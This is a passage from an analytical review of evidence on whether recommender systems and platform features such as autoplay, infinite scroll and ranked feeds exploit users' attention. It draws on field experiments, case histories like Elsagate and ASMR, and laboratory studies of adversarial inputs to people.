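where u is the user and c is the context. Software thus supplies both the variation and the selection. At Upworthy, a winning pattern had to appear in something an editor had written, while in this system it could appear without anyone having thought of it. The language model learned from human writing, though, so its candidates also start from human habits. The paper's own example of what the system can pick up is a group of users who prefer curiosity-driven titles to informative ones.

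## Field experiments that switch off a feature or the ranking

Most A/B tests compare a new version of a service with the current one, but researchers can also remove one part of a working service for randomly chosen users and measure how much less they use it. If sessions are a third shorter without autoplay, autoplay accounts for a third of current session length.

An experiment that switches off autoplay can't identify who came up with it, because the result would be the same whether it was an engineer, a television scheduler or a search program. But experiments of this kind can help to show how much automated search matters, because people built autoplay and infinite scroll, whereas a recommender learns its ranking from behaviour. If the built features accounted for nearly all the extra time people spend, the learned ranking would have little effect on attention, whatever techniques the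 recommender had found.

### Netflix without autoplay

Schaffner and colleagues (2024) recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States in the summer of 2023 for *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*. Half, chosen at random, switched off autoplay in their account settings, and the others left it on. A browser extension checked the setting. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix, and the team compared the study period with the previous six months.

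Switching off autoplay reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes, relative to the control group. Before the study, participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day and 56 minutes a session. The pause between episodes grew by only 24 seconds on average, so viewers made little extra effort, but they regained a stopping point. One participant said that having to start each episode by hand made it obvious that they were already on their third.

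The result for sessions is easier to interpret than the daily figure. Both groups watched more per day during the study than before it, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the increase was smaller in the group without autoplay. Session length stayed about the same in the control group and fell in the group without autoplay. Some of the lost minutes may have been time when participants were asleep, since several said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep and the records don't show whether anyone was awake.

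Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% disagreed that they liked the next item to start automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. Autoplay looks most like an exploit for that third, who had tried both settings and preferred the one that made them watch less. That share could be higher among all Netflix users, because the study excluded anyone who had already switched autoplay off.

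### Infinite scroll in an online shop

Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, tested infinite scroll by adding it to its search results. Dan McKinley, an engineer on the search team, used the test as an example of a badly managed project in a talk, *Design for Continuous Experimentation* (McKinley, 2012). The team had built the feature expecting to release it, because they thought it was obvious that showing shoppers more items faster would be an improvement.

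Visitors with infinite scroll saw fewer items than the control group, clicked on fewer and saved fewer as favourites. According to McKinley's written version of the talk, they also bought fewer items from search, but not fewer overall, because they found things to buy in other ways. McKinley doesn't give the size of any of these effects. The team spent a month looking for faults and sent someone to a public library to try the site on a very old computer. They found some bugs, but none explained the result.

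The team then tested its two assumptions separately. Showing more results on an ordinary page led slightly more people to open an item but did not increase purchases. Slowing down the search made no difference. Etsy dropped infinite scroll without learning why it had failed, since the new design had changed too many things at once.

One likely reason is that shoppers compare items and return to ones they have already seen, which critics had complained in 2006 was hard to do on an endless page. People passing the time in a social feed seldom need to go back. McKinley allowed that infinite scroll might work very well on other sites. Whether it holds attention evidently depends on what users came to do, so a list of exploits that names only the feature is missing important information. The same kind of A/B test could lead a shop to reject infinite scroll and a social network to keep it.

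### Feeds without the usual ranking

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The change substantially reduced users' time and activity on the platforms. Luo, Yao and Zhang put the reductions at roughly 20% to 50% across this study and one where people deactivated Facebook entirely, so the range isn't an estimate for chronological feeds alone (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026).

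A chronological feed still reflects people's tastes, because they chose most of the accounts in it. Guess and colleagues found that it contained more political content and more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed on both platforms, and a smaller amount of uncivil content on Facebook. Some people may have left sooner because of the extra politics.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, removed more of the selection. Working with an Indian video service similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop, Kalra replaced the ranked posts with random ones for 2 million users and compared them with 6 million others. The service assigned users itself, so the result doesn't depend on who volunteered. Over a month, time on the service fell by 35%. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212 on average. If both averages describe the same users, the time spent on each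 post changed by a factor of

(1 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.76.

People therefore spent about a quarter less time on each random post.

The 35% partly reflects time won from competitors, since the users most affected reported in a follow-up survey that they spent more time on other platforms. It also comes from a comparison with random selection, which is an unusually weak alternative. Even a list of the most popular posts would remove many that hardly anyone wants to see. Researchers need to compare personal ranking with such a list as well to find out how much it adds.

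### What personal recommendations add on Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, made that comparison with a statistical model. They used the choices of about 2 million American Netflix users, who had some 7,000 titles available, over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, the appeal of a title to a user on a given day is

appeal = fit with the user's tastes + a bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance.

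The model infers tastes from what the user has watched before. It estimates the bonus from variation in what Netflix shows to otherwise similar people, some of which is random because the recommender tries things out in order to learn. The team then simulated three other recommenders and estimated how much engagement would fall:

- by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random;
- by 12% if everyone saw the same list of popular titles;
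- by 4% with matrix factorization, an older method that infers tastes from a grid of who watched what, and which Netflix had used about ten years earlier.

In this model, a popularity list recovers only a quarter of what Netflix would lose with random recommendations, and matching recommendations to individual viewers accounts for the rest.

These results come from simulations. Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a real experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of how people would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what they did. But the changes in that experiment were no larger than those in Netflix's routine tests, and replacing the whole recommender would be a far bigger change. The researchers point out that users might also trust a worse recommender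 less, which would make the losses greater.

The model also separates the reasons people watch what Netflix recommends. People who get a recommendation for a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't get one. About 51% of that gap exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 42% exists because those people respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would. Only 7% is the effect the recommendation would have on an average user, although even that roughly triples the user's small chance of watching the title.

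*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that measured the effect of recent improvements directly. Netflix divided 8.5 million subscribers into a group that received every update to the recommender and a group that kept the old version for 60 days. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. The second increase is about a twentieth of the 4% estimated with the model for the advance over matrix factorization. Netflix staff and contractors carried out both studies, and the company has an interest in showing that its recommender is valuable.

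### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

Luo and colleagues studied a live recommender by adding to its choices. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m.:

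score = the recommender's usual score for this user and video + b,

where b is a fixed bonus. The bonus ended as soon as a user had received one of the clips. The platform typically served each person about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one of them.

During the campaign, people in this group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall than the control group. Their night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Only 18% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole increase, they nearly doubled night use among the people who received one because of the campaign.

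Luo and colleagues explain this as an unintended effect of how the recommender learns. A recommender that rarely shows someone celebrity videos collects little data on whether that person likes them. The campaign made it show one, and the person's response then influenced later predictions. In the following weeks, the group's feeds contained more celebrity news, games and anime, and less about books and cars. Live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, gained no viewing time.

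But the changes in the feeds were very small. The share of celebrity videos rose from 2.03% to about 2.06% in the campaign week. In a feed of 400 videos a day, that is one extra video about every eight days, averaged over the whole group. Such a small shift could hardly raise night use by 15% unless the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. People played a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, which fits that explanation but also fits a simpler one, that the celebrities made people want to watch more video.

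If the learning explanation is right, people had to supply the variation before the recommender could use it. The recommender could select what worked, but it had not been showing celebrity videos to some of the users who would have liked them. It also learned about those users' tastes rather than finding a new way to hold attention, since publishers had long known that celebrities attract an audience.

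### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, removed toxic content but left the ranking and the interface unchanged. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. It hid any text that software estimated more than 30% of people would call rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The next item moved up to fill the gap, so most people would not easily have noticed.

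On Facebook the extension hid 4.9% of the content, and active time fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day. On YouTube, where it hid comments but not videos, time fell by 6.8%. Time on Twitter didn't change reliably, although people opened the site less often. Advertising views fell by 27% on Facebook (2.3 a day) and by 6% on Twitter (0.5 a day). The team counted advertisements hidden by the extension as views, so the hiding could not have caused these falls directly.

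People made up for much of the lost time by spending 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing. That is about as much time as Facebook and YouTube had lost together. Toxic posts may therefore help a platform take attention from its rivals more than they increase the total time people spend online.

Any interference with a ranked feed might make it less engaging, whatever the hidden posts contain. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues answer this objection with an earlier Facebook experiment, in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources had no effect on time spent. This shows that some changes to a feed don't reduce engagement, but a closer comparison would hide an equal number of randomly chosen polite posts from a third group. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, where participants did just over half of their Facebook browsing, so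 hiding toxic posts on every device could have a larger effect.

### How the sizes compare

| Service and change | Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, autoplay off | Viewing per day | −21 minutes | Measured |
| Netflix, autoplay off | Length of a session | −17.6 minutes | Measured |
| Etsy, infinite scroll added to search | Items seen, clicked and saved | Lower, size not given | Measured |
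| Facebook and Instagram, newest posts first | Time spent | "Substantially" lower | Measured |
| TipTop, random posts | Time spent | −35% | Measured |
| Netflix, random titles | Chance of watching on a given day | −16% | Modelled |
| Netflix, popularity list | Chance of watching on a given day | −12% | Modelled |
| Netflix, matrix factorization | Chance of watching on a given day | −4% | Modelled |
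| Netflix, two months of updates added | Viewing hours | +0.37% | Measured |
| Chinese video app, one sleep reminder promoted | Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | Measured |
| Facebook, toxic posts hidden | Active time | −9.2% | Measured |
| Facebook, toxic posts hidden | Advertising views | −27% | Measured |

Ranking these figures by size would be a mistake, because even the two sets of results for Netflix describe different behaviour. The model counts whether a person watched anything on a given day, so one episode counts the same as five. Autoplay takes effect after the first episode has begun, so it could add an hour to every session without changing the model's measure.

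The experiments also differ in whom they studied and for how long. The autoplay figure comes from about two weeks of data on 76 fairly heavy viewers, who spent 86% of their viewing time on series, for which autoplay is most useful. The TipTop figure comes from millions of people over a month. Small percentages can matter a great deal to a company, since 0.37% of Netflix's viewing is a very large number of hours.

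Even with a single measure on a single service, the effects of removing features separately wouldn't add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose that people spend 60 minutes a day on an app with both autoplay and personal ranking, 40 without autoplay, 35 without the ranking and 30 with neither. Removing autoplay cuts use by 20 minutes and removing the ranking cuts it by 25, for a total of 45, but removing both cuts it by only 30. Each feature makes the other more effective, because autoplay holds people longer when the next video suits them. The features produce 15 of the 60 minutes only in combination, so those minutes can't be attributed to either one alone.

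To divide the effect properly between the feature and the ranking, researchers would have to test all four combinations on the same service. *WatchLens* (2026), which presents a platform for experiments on video recommendation, reports a trial with 30 students that varied only how the software chose recommendations for the page where a video plays. The interface and the pool of videos stayed the same. The results suggested that the method of choosing recommendations affected both how long people watched a video and whether they went on to another. Repeating the trial with and without autoplay, on many more people, would test all four combinations.

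Built features and learned ranking both clearly matter, but the available evidence doesn't allow a precise division between them. The TipTop result is the strongest evidence that ranking matters, because time on the app fell by a third even though people could still swipe through an endless supply of videos.

### Better matching or an exploit

Personalized ranking may keep people watching mainly because it finds things they are glad to watch, so a large effect of ranking doesn't mean that the recommender has found an exploit. Customers would also leave a bookshop sooner if it shelved its books at random, but that wouldn't mean the usual arrangement had been exploiting them.

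Some of the Netflix evidence supports this view. In the experiment with frozen recommendations, the updates led people to watch 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and to give 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. Viewing also moved from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones. If the updates had relied on a trick that works on nearly everybody, viewing would more likely have concentrated on the titles that used it. But people gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of the titles they were asked to rate, although the ratio of positive to negative ratings didn't change measurably. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the share fell because people were also playing titles they would otherwise have skipped. A recommender could still spread viewing out by exploiting different weaknesses in different people, as well as by matching them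 better. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about whether users benefit.

The TipTop experiment provides evidence that some users have a stable taste for toxic posts. The people who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand saw 49% fewer once their feeds were random, while those who had seen the fewest saw slightly more. Across all users, the chance that someone who saw a toxic post would share it rose by 18%. Kalra concludes that people look for posts that suit their existing tastes even when the feed no longer supplies them as easily. Judging by their behaviour, the ranking had apparently been giving many of these users what they wanted, though they might not have endorsed it on reflection.

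Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tried to separate the two in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, even though clicking took time and earned them nothing. The team also asked how much people would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. They seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They wanted about the same for a post with swearing as for a milder version, and found the post with swearing more entertaining.

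A recommender that counts clicks would treat the two kinds of toxic post alike. The swearing may just have amused people, but the hateful post is a plausible attention exploit, because it drew people into a discussion even though they apparently disliked reading it. The exploit is also an old one, since the Italian students reacted in much the same way to a row on a talk show, which television producers had included on purpose. They watched more of the show when it contained a row, but rated it lower.

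## What live recommenders brought to the surface

Arguments and insults held audiences long before recommenders existed. Some other content that became popular on recommended feeds looks much less familiar. Examples include videos of hands opening toy eggs for an hour, cartoon pigs suffering at the dentist, comedy clips stacked on top of phone game footage, and strangers whispering into microphones. If optimization has found exploits that people didn't know about, these are obvious places to look.

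### Surprise eggs and unboxing

Surprise-egg videos became very popular on YouTube. *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (Bridle, 2017) quotes an article about a channel that had posted 4,426 videos of eggs and other toys being opened and drawn nearly six billion views. Another such channel, DisneyCollectorBR, has more than ten million subscribers and was once among the biggest on YouTube, according to Tubefilter (2025).

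The product is much older than the videos. The Italian firm Ferrero has sold Kinder Surprise eggs since 1974, and modelled them on an Easter custom of giving children large chocolate eggs with toys inside. Japanese vending machines were selling toys in capsules by the 1960s. Mental Floss' *What the Labubu Blind Box Craze Has in Common With Gambling* traces the idea to Japanese "lucky bags", which fabric shops are thought to have used from the 1860s to clear out offcuts. Technology enthusiasts were also filming themselves unpacking phones and games consoles before toy channels adopted the format.

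In The Atlantic's *The Algorithm That Makes Preschoolers Obsessed With YouTube*, the developmental psychologist Rachel Barr says that the craze isn't really novel, because young children like things being enclosed and unwrapped. That explains the psychological mechanism but not quite the form, since a child who watches the video doesn't get the toy, as they would from buying a sealed packet. The closest earlier forms are probably the toy commercial and the birthday party where somebody else opens the presents. But a commercial lasts half a minute, and some egg videos last more than an hour. Few television producers would have considered an hour of unwrapping, so there is a stronger case for calling this format non-obvious than for MrBeast's closed mouth.

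People still had the idea and made the videos. YouTube's recommender may have revealed how much of this material small children would watch, which no broadcaster had tried to find out. Even that is uncertain, because view counts measure a toddler's attention poorly. Bridle points out that bots produce some of the views and that small children tap the list of suggestions at random. The Children's Television Workshop's test for *Sesame Street*, which used slides to try to draw a child's eyes away from the show, would give a better answer.

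### How creators and rankings feed each other

The Atlantic describes a loop that turns one odd video into thousands. Children watch the same kinds of video repeatedly. Creators notice what is popular and imitate it, children click on the imitations, and the recommender shows them more, which gives creators a reason to make still more.

Nathalie Clark, a former intensive-care nurse who co-created the channel Toys Unlimited, told the magazine that a channel known for one theme can't easily switch to another. "Honestly, YouTube picks for you," she said. *Paw Patrol*, a television cartoon about rescue dogs, was popular at the time, so her channel made a lot of *Paw Patrol* videos. The ranking influenced her choice of theme, but the theme came from television. She also said nobody really understands the algorithm. Creators can see their own figures and which of one another's videos are popular,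 but they have to guess why.

A recommender learns from behaviour that it has influenced, a loop that Lerman describes. Creators add a second loop by changing the stock of videos that the algorithm can choose from. This makes the system a more powerful search than a recommender with a fixed catalogue. But a creator who copies last week's hit and changes one detail will mostly find similar videos.

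Videos that combine several hits can end up further from the originals. Bridle describes creators cramming popular search terms into their titles and acting out the result. One such term is "Finger Family", a nursery rhyme that already had at least 17 million versions on YouTube. Bounce Patrol, a group of human performers, sang it as farm animals, safari animals and Batman villains. Other channels assembled stock animation, music and keywords automatically. Bridle found a video whose title combined "Wrong Heads", "Learn Colors" and "Finger Family" with several other popular search terms. In it, cartoon heads float past the wrong bodies while a girl cries.

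Probably nobody planned that video as a whole, but its channel had only 170 subscribers and very few views, so the video's strangeness doesn't show that it was effective. Bridle draws a comparison with T-shirts designed by software that paired a slogan with an unchecked list of verbs. Some of the shirts offered for sale urged people to "Keep Calm" and commit violent crimes. Quite possibly nobody ever bought one, so customers may not have selected any of these variants.

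Variants have since become much faster to make. *After One-Click Video* (2026) comes from a team that has made professional short videos for more than ten years. The team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video built on moving graphics. With a language model writing the program that draws each frame, it can make three to five a day, 15 to 25 times as many. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, explain that platforms' payments for viral content have attracted creators who use generative AI to exploit those payments. A TikTok search for "pet dance motorcycle" brings up hundreds of generated videos of animals. As software produces more of the variants, the historical cases become a less reliable guide to what the loop can find.

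### The disturbing children's videos of 2017

In 2017 parents and journalists drew attention to videos that showed Peppa Pig, Spider-Man, Elsa from *Frozen* and other characters in violent or sexual scenes. The affair became known as Elsagate. Bridle describes a video in which a dentist more or less tortures Peppa, who then turns into a series of Iron Man robots and dances to a song about colours. Bridle argued that people and machines were together frightening children "automatically and at scale", but couldn't tell where the automation began.

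*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) measured how common such videos were. Three people labelled each of about 5,000 videos, and the team used the labels to train software that could tell appropriate from inappropriate videos with 84.3% accuracy. The software flagged as inappropriate 1.05% of 233,337 videos related to Elsagate and 0.45% of 154,957 other children's videos.

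The team then simulated a toddler's browsing with a program that entered a search term, picked one of the top ten results at random, and followed randomly chosen recommendations for ten steps. These walks reached at least one inappropriate video 3.5% of the time when they started from Elsagate search terms from which the team had removed inappropriate words, and 1.3% of the time when they started from ordinary children's terms. At the lower rate, a child who took 100 independent walks would have a 73% chance of meeting at least one such video.

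The true rates may be considerably higher. The team checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that the software had classified as appropriate during the walks and found that about five (1.6%) were disturbing. At that rate, the software missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, compared with the 338 it flagged. The estimate is rough because so few disturbing videos were found in the sample.

A high rate would still not show that the recommender had discovered a weakness in children. Three of the team's other results suggest that it hadn't:

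- Most of the inappropriate videos turned up near the start of a walk, so following recommendations did not lead steadily towards worse material.
- Among the Elsagate-related videos, 0.64% of the recommendations attached to an appropriate video led to an inappropriate one. For inappropriate videos the figure was 3.3%. The recommender therefore grouped such videos to some extent, but about 97% of the recommendations led back to appropriate ones.
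- In the hand-labelled Elsagate sample, suitable videos had substantially more views than disturbing ones. If frightening scenes held toddlers especially well, one would expect the reverse, unless parents or YouTube had stepped in.

Papadamou and colleagues found that the disturbing videos used much the same titles, tags and thumbnails as harmless ones, and concluded that uploaders were trying to get them recommended to toddlers. This counterfeiting gets the videos past both the ranking system and parents. Children were looking for Peppa Pig, and the violence may have added nothing to the videos' appeal. Slow removal also helped keep the videos in circulation. By May 2019 only 20.5% of the labelled disturbing videos had gone offline, and *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) shows examples still available three years later.

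The content has precedents too, since adults have long made frightening stories for children and crude parodies of children's characters. In Heinrich Hoffmann's *Struwwelpeter*, a German picture book of 1845, a tailor cuts off a boy's thumbs because he sucks them. The new element was that a parody could appear next to the original in a list that a three-year-old was using alone.

### Split-screen videos

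Split-screen or "sludge" videos play two unrelated clips at once. Typically, the top half shows a scene from a cartoon such as *Family Guy* and the bottom half shows someone playing *Subway Surfers*, an endless running game for phones. The format seems to target wandering attention, and it's plausible that an algorithm found it.

The online encyclopedia Know Your Meme gives a different history. In the autumn of 2022, TikTok accounts that posted stolen *Family Guy* episodes added a second clip underneath, and they didn't have the trouble with copyright claims that similar YouTube channels were having. They borrowed the layout from earlier videos in which a computer voice read Reddit stories over game footage. According to the encyclopedia, the first account to do this can't be identified because many of the channels have since disappeared.

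If this account is right, people first used split-screen to get past a copyright system, and any effect on viewers was a side effect. A variant that holds attention could therefore have arisen without anyone looking for it. The format's success would also be hard to interpret, because a video that stays online collects more views than one removed by a copyright claim, whether or not the second clip holds anybody's attention.

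Imitation and money explain much of the later spread. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes thousands of people using AI tools to put celebrity clips next to *Minecraft* footage, and an industry that sells them templates, editing and "metas" (current strategies for going viral). Many were trying to earn money from a TikTok programme that paid for longer videos. Template sellers have reason to promote whatever is easy to produce, so a format can spread among creators faster than viewers' behaviour would justify.

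There is little evidence about how split-screen videos affect viewers. *Split-Screen Distraction* reports two preregistered studies, with 75 and 100 participants, who watched videos both with and without a second clip. The extra clip had no clear effect on memory and did not change how hard people found it to pay attention. In the second study, people rated the plain videos as more interesting. But people in a laboratory aren't deciding whether to swipe to the next video, as they would be in a feed. A better test would add game footage to randomly chosen copies of the same clip in a live feed and compare when people stopped watching.

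The habit of watching two things at once may predate sludge videos. PetaPixel's *The Rise of ‘Sludge’ Videos* (2024) connects the format with research by the British regulator Ofcom, which found that children were increasingly watching two clips at the same time. PetaPixel reported those findings in 2023, after the format appeared, so they don't establish which came first. But televisions with a second picture in the corner had been on sale for decades, and many people already played phone games while watching television.

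### ASMR

Autonomous sensory meridian response, or ASMR, is a pleasant tingling in the scalp and neck that some people feel when they hear whispering, tapping or other soft sounds. Of these cases, it comes closest to a response that people didn't know they had. Many who felt it had assumed they were the only ones, and psychologists had no established name for it.

People discovered autonomous sensory meridian response (ASMR) by talking to each other. In 2007 a member of an online health forum described the sensation and asked whether anyone else felt it, and others replied with their own triggers. By 2009 somebody had started a YouTube channel devoted to whispering. In 2010 Jennifer Allen, who had found the discussions online, proposed the name and started a Facebook group. YouTube didn't begin ranking videos by watch time until 2012, when the community already had a name, a list of triggers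 and creators who made recordings on purpose.

Traces of the feeling also appear in older media. Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* (1925) describes a nursemaid's voice that pleasantly rasps a man's spine. Many people report the feeling when they watch Bob Ross, whose gentle painting lessons ran on American television until 1994. Broadcasters had therefore supplied the trigger for years, apparently without knowing its effect on some viewers.

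Recommenders later brought ASMR to people who had never heard of it, and creators outside the community adopted it. Tubefilter reports that the woman behind DisneyCollectorBR has switched from unboxing videos to drawing tutorials with ASMR sounds. Many listeners choose these recordings to relax or fall asleep, so ASMR is often not an exploit. The case shows that an unrecorded response can come to light when people who share it meet online, without any automated search.

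### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Creators usually have to guess why a ranking favours one post over another, but internal Facebook documents show the weights behind one change and how some publishers and political parties responded to it. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would give more weight to posts that started conversations, which it called "meaningful social interactions". Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the documents, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported on them in 2021.

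In a simplified version of Facebook's scoring, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. A post with 100 likes and two long comments would score 160, while one with 20 likes and 20 long comments would score 620. People who disagree with a post often have more to write than people who like it. Facebook's staff chose the weights, but the weights could favour an increase in anger even if the staff did not intend one.

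Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook later that year that the change rewarded divisive material. He cited the success of a list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or see their work do poorly. Facebook's researchers also heard from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the change.

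These accounts document the whole loop, including the creators' reasons, which view counts don't show. They are less reliable as measurements, because a party has an interest in blaming Facebook for its own attacks and nobody compared these parties with parties the change hadn't affected. Even if the Polish estimate is exact, the party didn't learn anything new about voters. Campaigners had attacked their opponents for centuries, and the new weights made more frequent attacks worthwhile.

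### What Twitter's ranking favoured

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured what Twitter's ranking selected from tweets people had already written, which can't be learned from publishers' complaints. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through all of these tweets in random order, rating the emotions in each tweet and their own reaction, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

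| Measure | Ranked feed compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random tweet from the other feed 63% of the time. For political tweets, this would rise to 70%, but people would want the ranked tweet more than the other only 45% of the time. The ranking therefore showed people angrier political tweets than they would have seen from their own choice of accounts, and they liked those tweets slightly less. Since Twitter's own tests had found that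 the ranking increased time on the site, this is good evidence that what kept people there differed from what they said they wanted.

The gap for hostility towards the other side is smaller than it looks in the table. Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets to put the ones they most wanted first. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranking, so some people evidently want to read them.

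The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study recorded only the top of each feed. The ranking also influenced the newest-first feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Creators may already have learned to write angrier tweets, which would appear in both feeds, so the comparison could understate the ranking's long-run effect.

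*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises Twitter's own experiment on about two million users, in which the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources but showed no sign of favouring extreme groups.

Twitter's ranking amplified anger at opponents, which newspapers had already profited from in the nineteenth century. People wrote the tweets, and the software selected them by predicted engagement. The study was not designed to find unfamiliar patterns. Its survey covered only emotions and hostilities that the researchers had listed in advance, so it would have missed any other pattern the ranking favoured.

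### Matching one person at one moment

Matching videos to individual people has a better claim to being new. A recommender might learn that someone who usually ignores videos about break-ups will watch ten in a row at two in the morning after a quarrel. Like Netflix's personalised artwork, this applies an old sales method on a scale that no editor could manage. But the software might also use some patterns that no salesperson has noticed.

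Creators make the videos in a feed, but nobody decides the order in which a particular viewer sees them. There are about 37 quadrillion ways to choose ten videos from 50 and put them in order. Television schedulers knew a few useful sequences, such as placing a difficult programme between two popular ones. A recommender constantly produces new sequences and records how people respond, so in this one respect software supplies both the variation and the selection.

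*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the sequence of videos on TikTok matters. In the study, 68 people browsed their own feeds for two ten-minute sessions, and the researchers secretly removed a small, random share of the videos from one session. People rated that session as worse. If the videos in a feed were interchangeable, skipping a few should have made little difference. But the study was small, and it measured only whether people enjoyed the feed, which isn't enough to make the sequence much of an exploit.

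The same team analysed viewing histories covering 2.65 million videos. Feeds became more individual over time and did not drift towards popular videos, which fits personal matching. But contrary to what many users believe, the recommendations did not reflect actions users had just performed. That is evidence against TikTok adjusting to a person's state from minute to minute, at least in response to likes and shares. It could still be using subtler signals, such as a pause before swiping.

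Other records from TikTok users don't show the software getting steadily better at holding people to the end of each video. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), most participants finished between 20% and 60% of the videos they watched. The researchers expected this share to rise as TikTok learned about each person, but it stayed roughly stable even as people spent more time on the app and liked more videos. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found no difference in how often groups with different levels of TikTok addiction finished videos. However, finishing videos is a crude measure, because someone who skips nine videos hoping the tenth will be good may stay for hours, like the reader searching a plain list of posts.

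None of this evidence distinguishes a momentary weakness from ordinary taste. People reasonably want different things at different times, such as quiet music at night, so a recommender that responds to the hour may only be serving their tastes well. A platform could test for the difference by changing the ranking for randomly chosen users. It would remove all information about the present moment, including the time of day and the current session, but keep information about their lasting interests. The next day it would ask both these users and the others which videos they were glad to have watched.

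If viewing time and satisfaction both fell, tailoring the ranking to the moment had served people better. If satisfaction rose while viewing time fell, the tailoring had probably worked against them. To go further, researchers would need the platform's logs, including the videos it considered but did not show, its prediction for each one, and a few places in the feed filled at random. They could then compare how the same person, in different states, responded to similar videos.

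Even a clear result would show only that personal matching can be an exploit. To call it a new exploit, researchers would have to find a pattern that holds for many people, such as a particular order of videos that keeps tired viewers watching, and describe it well enough to check whether schedulers, salespeople and casino hosts already used it.

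## Laboratory searches for inputs that sway people

Several teams have built programs that search for adversarial inputs to people, meaning inputs that make someone respond wrongly or against their own aims, and have tested them on volunteers. Because the researchers built the searches themselves, they have records of what the software could vary, what score it was set to raise and which variants lost. Platforms usually keep such records private. The experiments measured choices, mistakes and trust, not time spent, so they are evidence of what automated search can find but only indirect evidence about attention.

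### An adversary trained on simulated players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a method with three steps:

1. People play a simple game under ordinary conditions, and a small neural network learns to predict each person's next move from the moves and rewards so far.
2. The team freezes this network and uses it as a simulated player. A second program, the adversary, controls part of the game and learns by trial and error how to get the simulated player to do what the researchers want. This takes hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than real people would sit through.
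3. New people play against the trained adversary.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | Comparison | Result with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | When each square paid a reward | 50% for each square | 70% of choices went to the target square |
| Pressing a key except when a rare shape appears | When the rare shape appeared | 9.5 errors with random timing | 11.7 errors |
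| Investing money with a partner | How much the partner paid back | Random repayments | The adversary earned significantly more |

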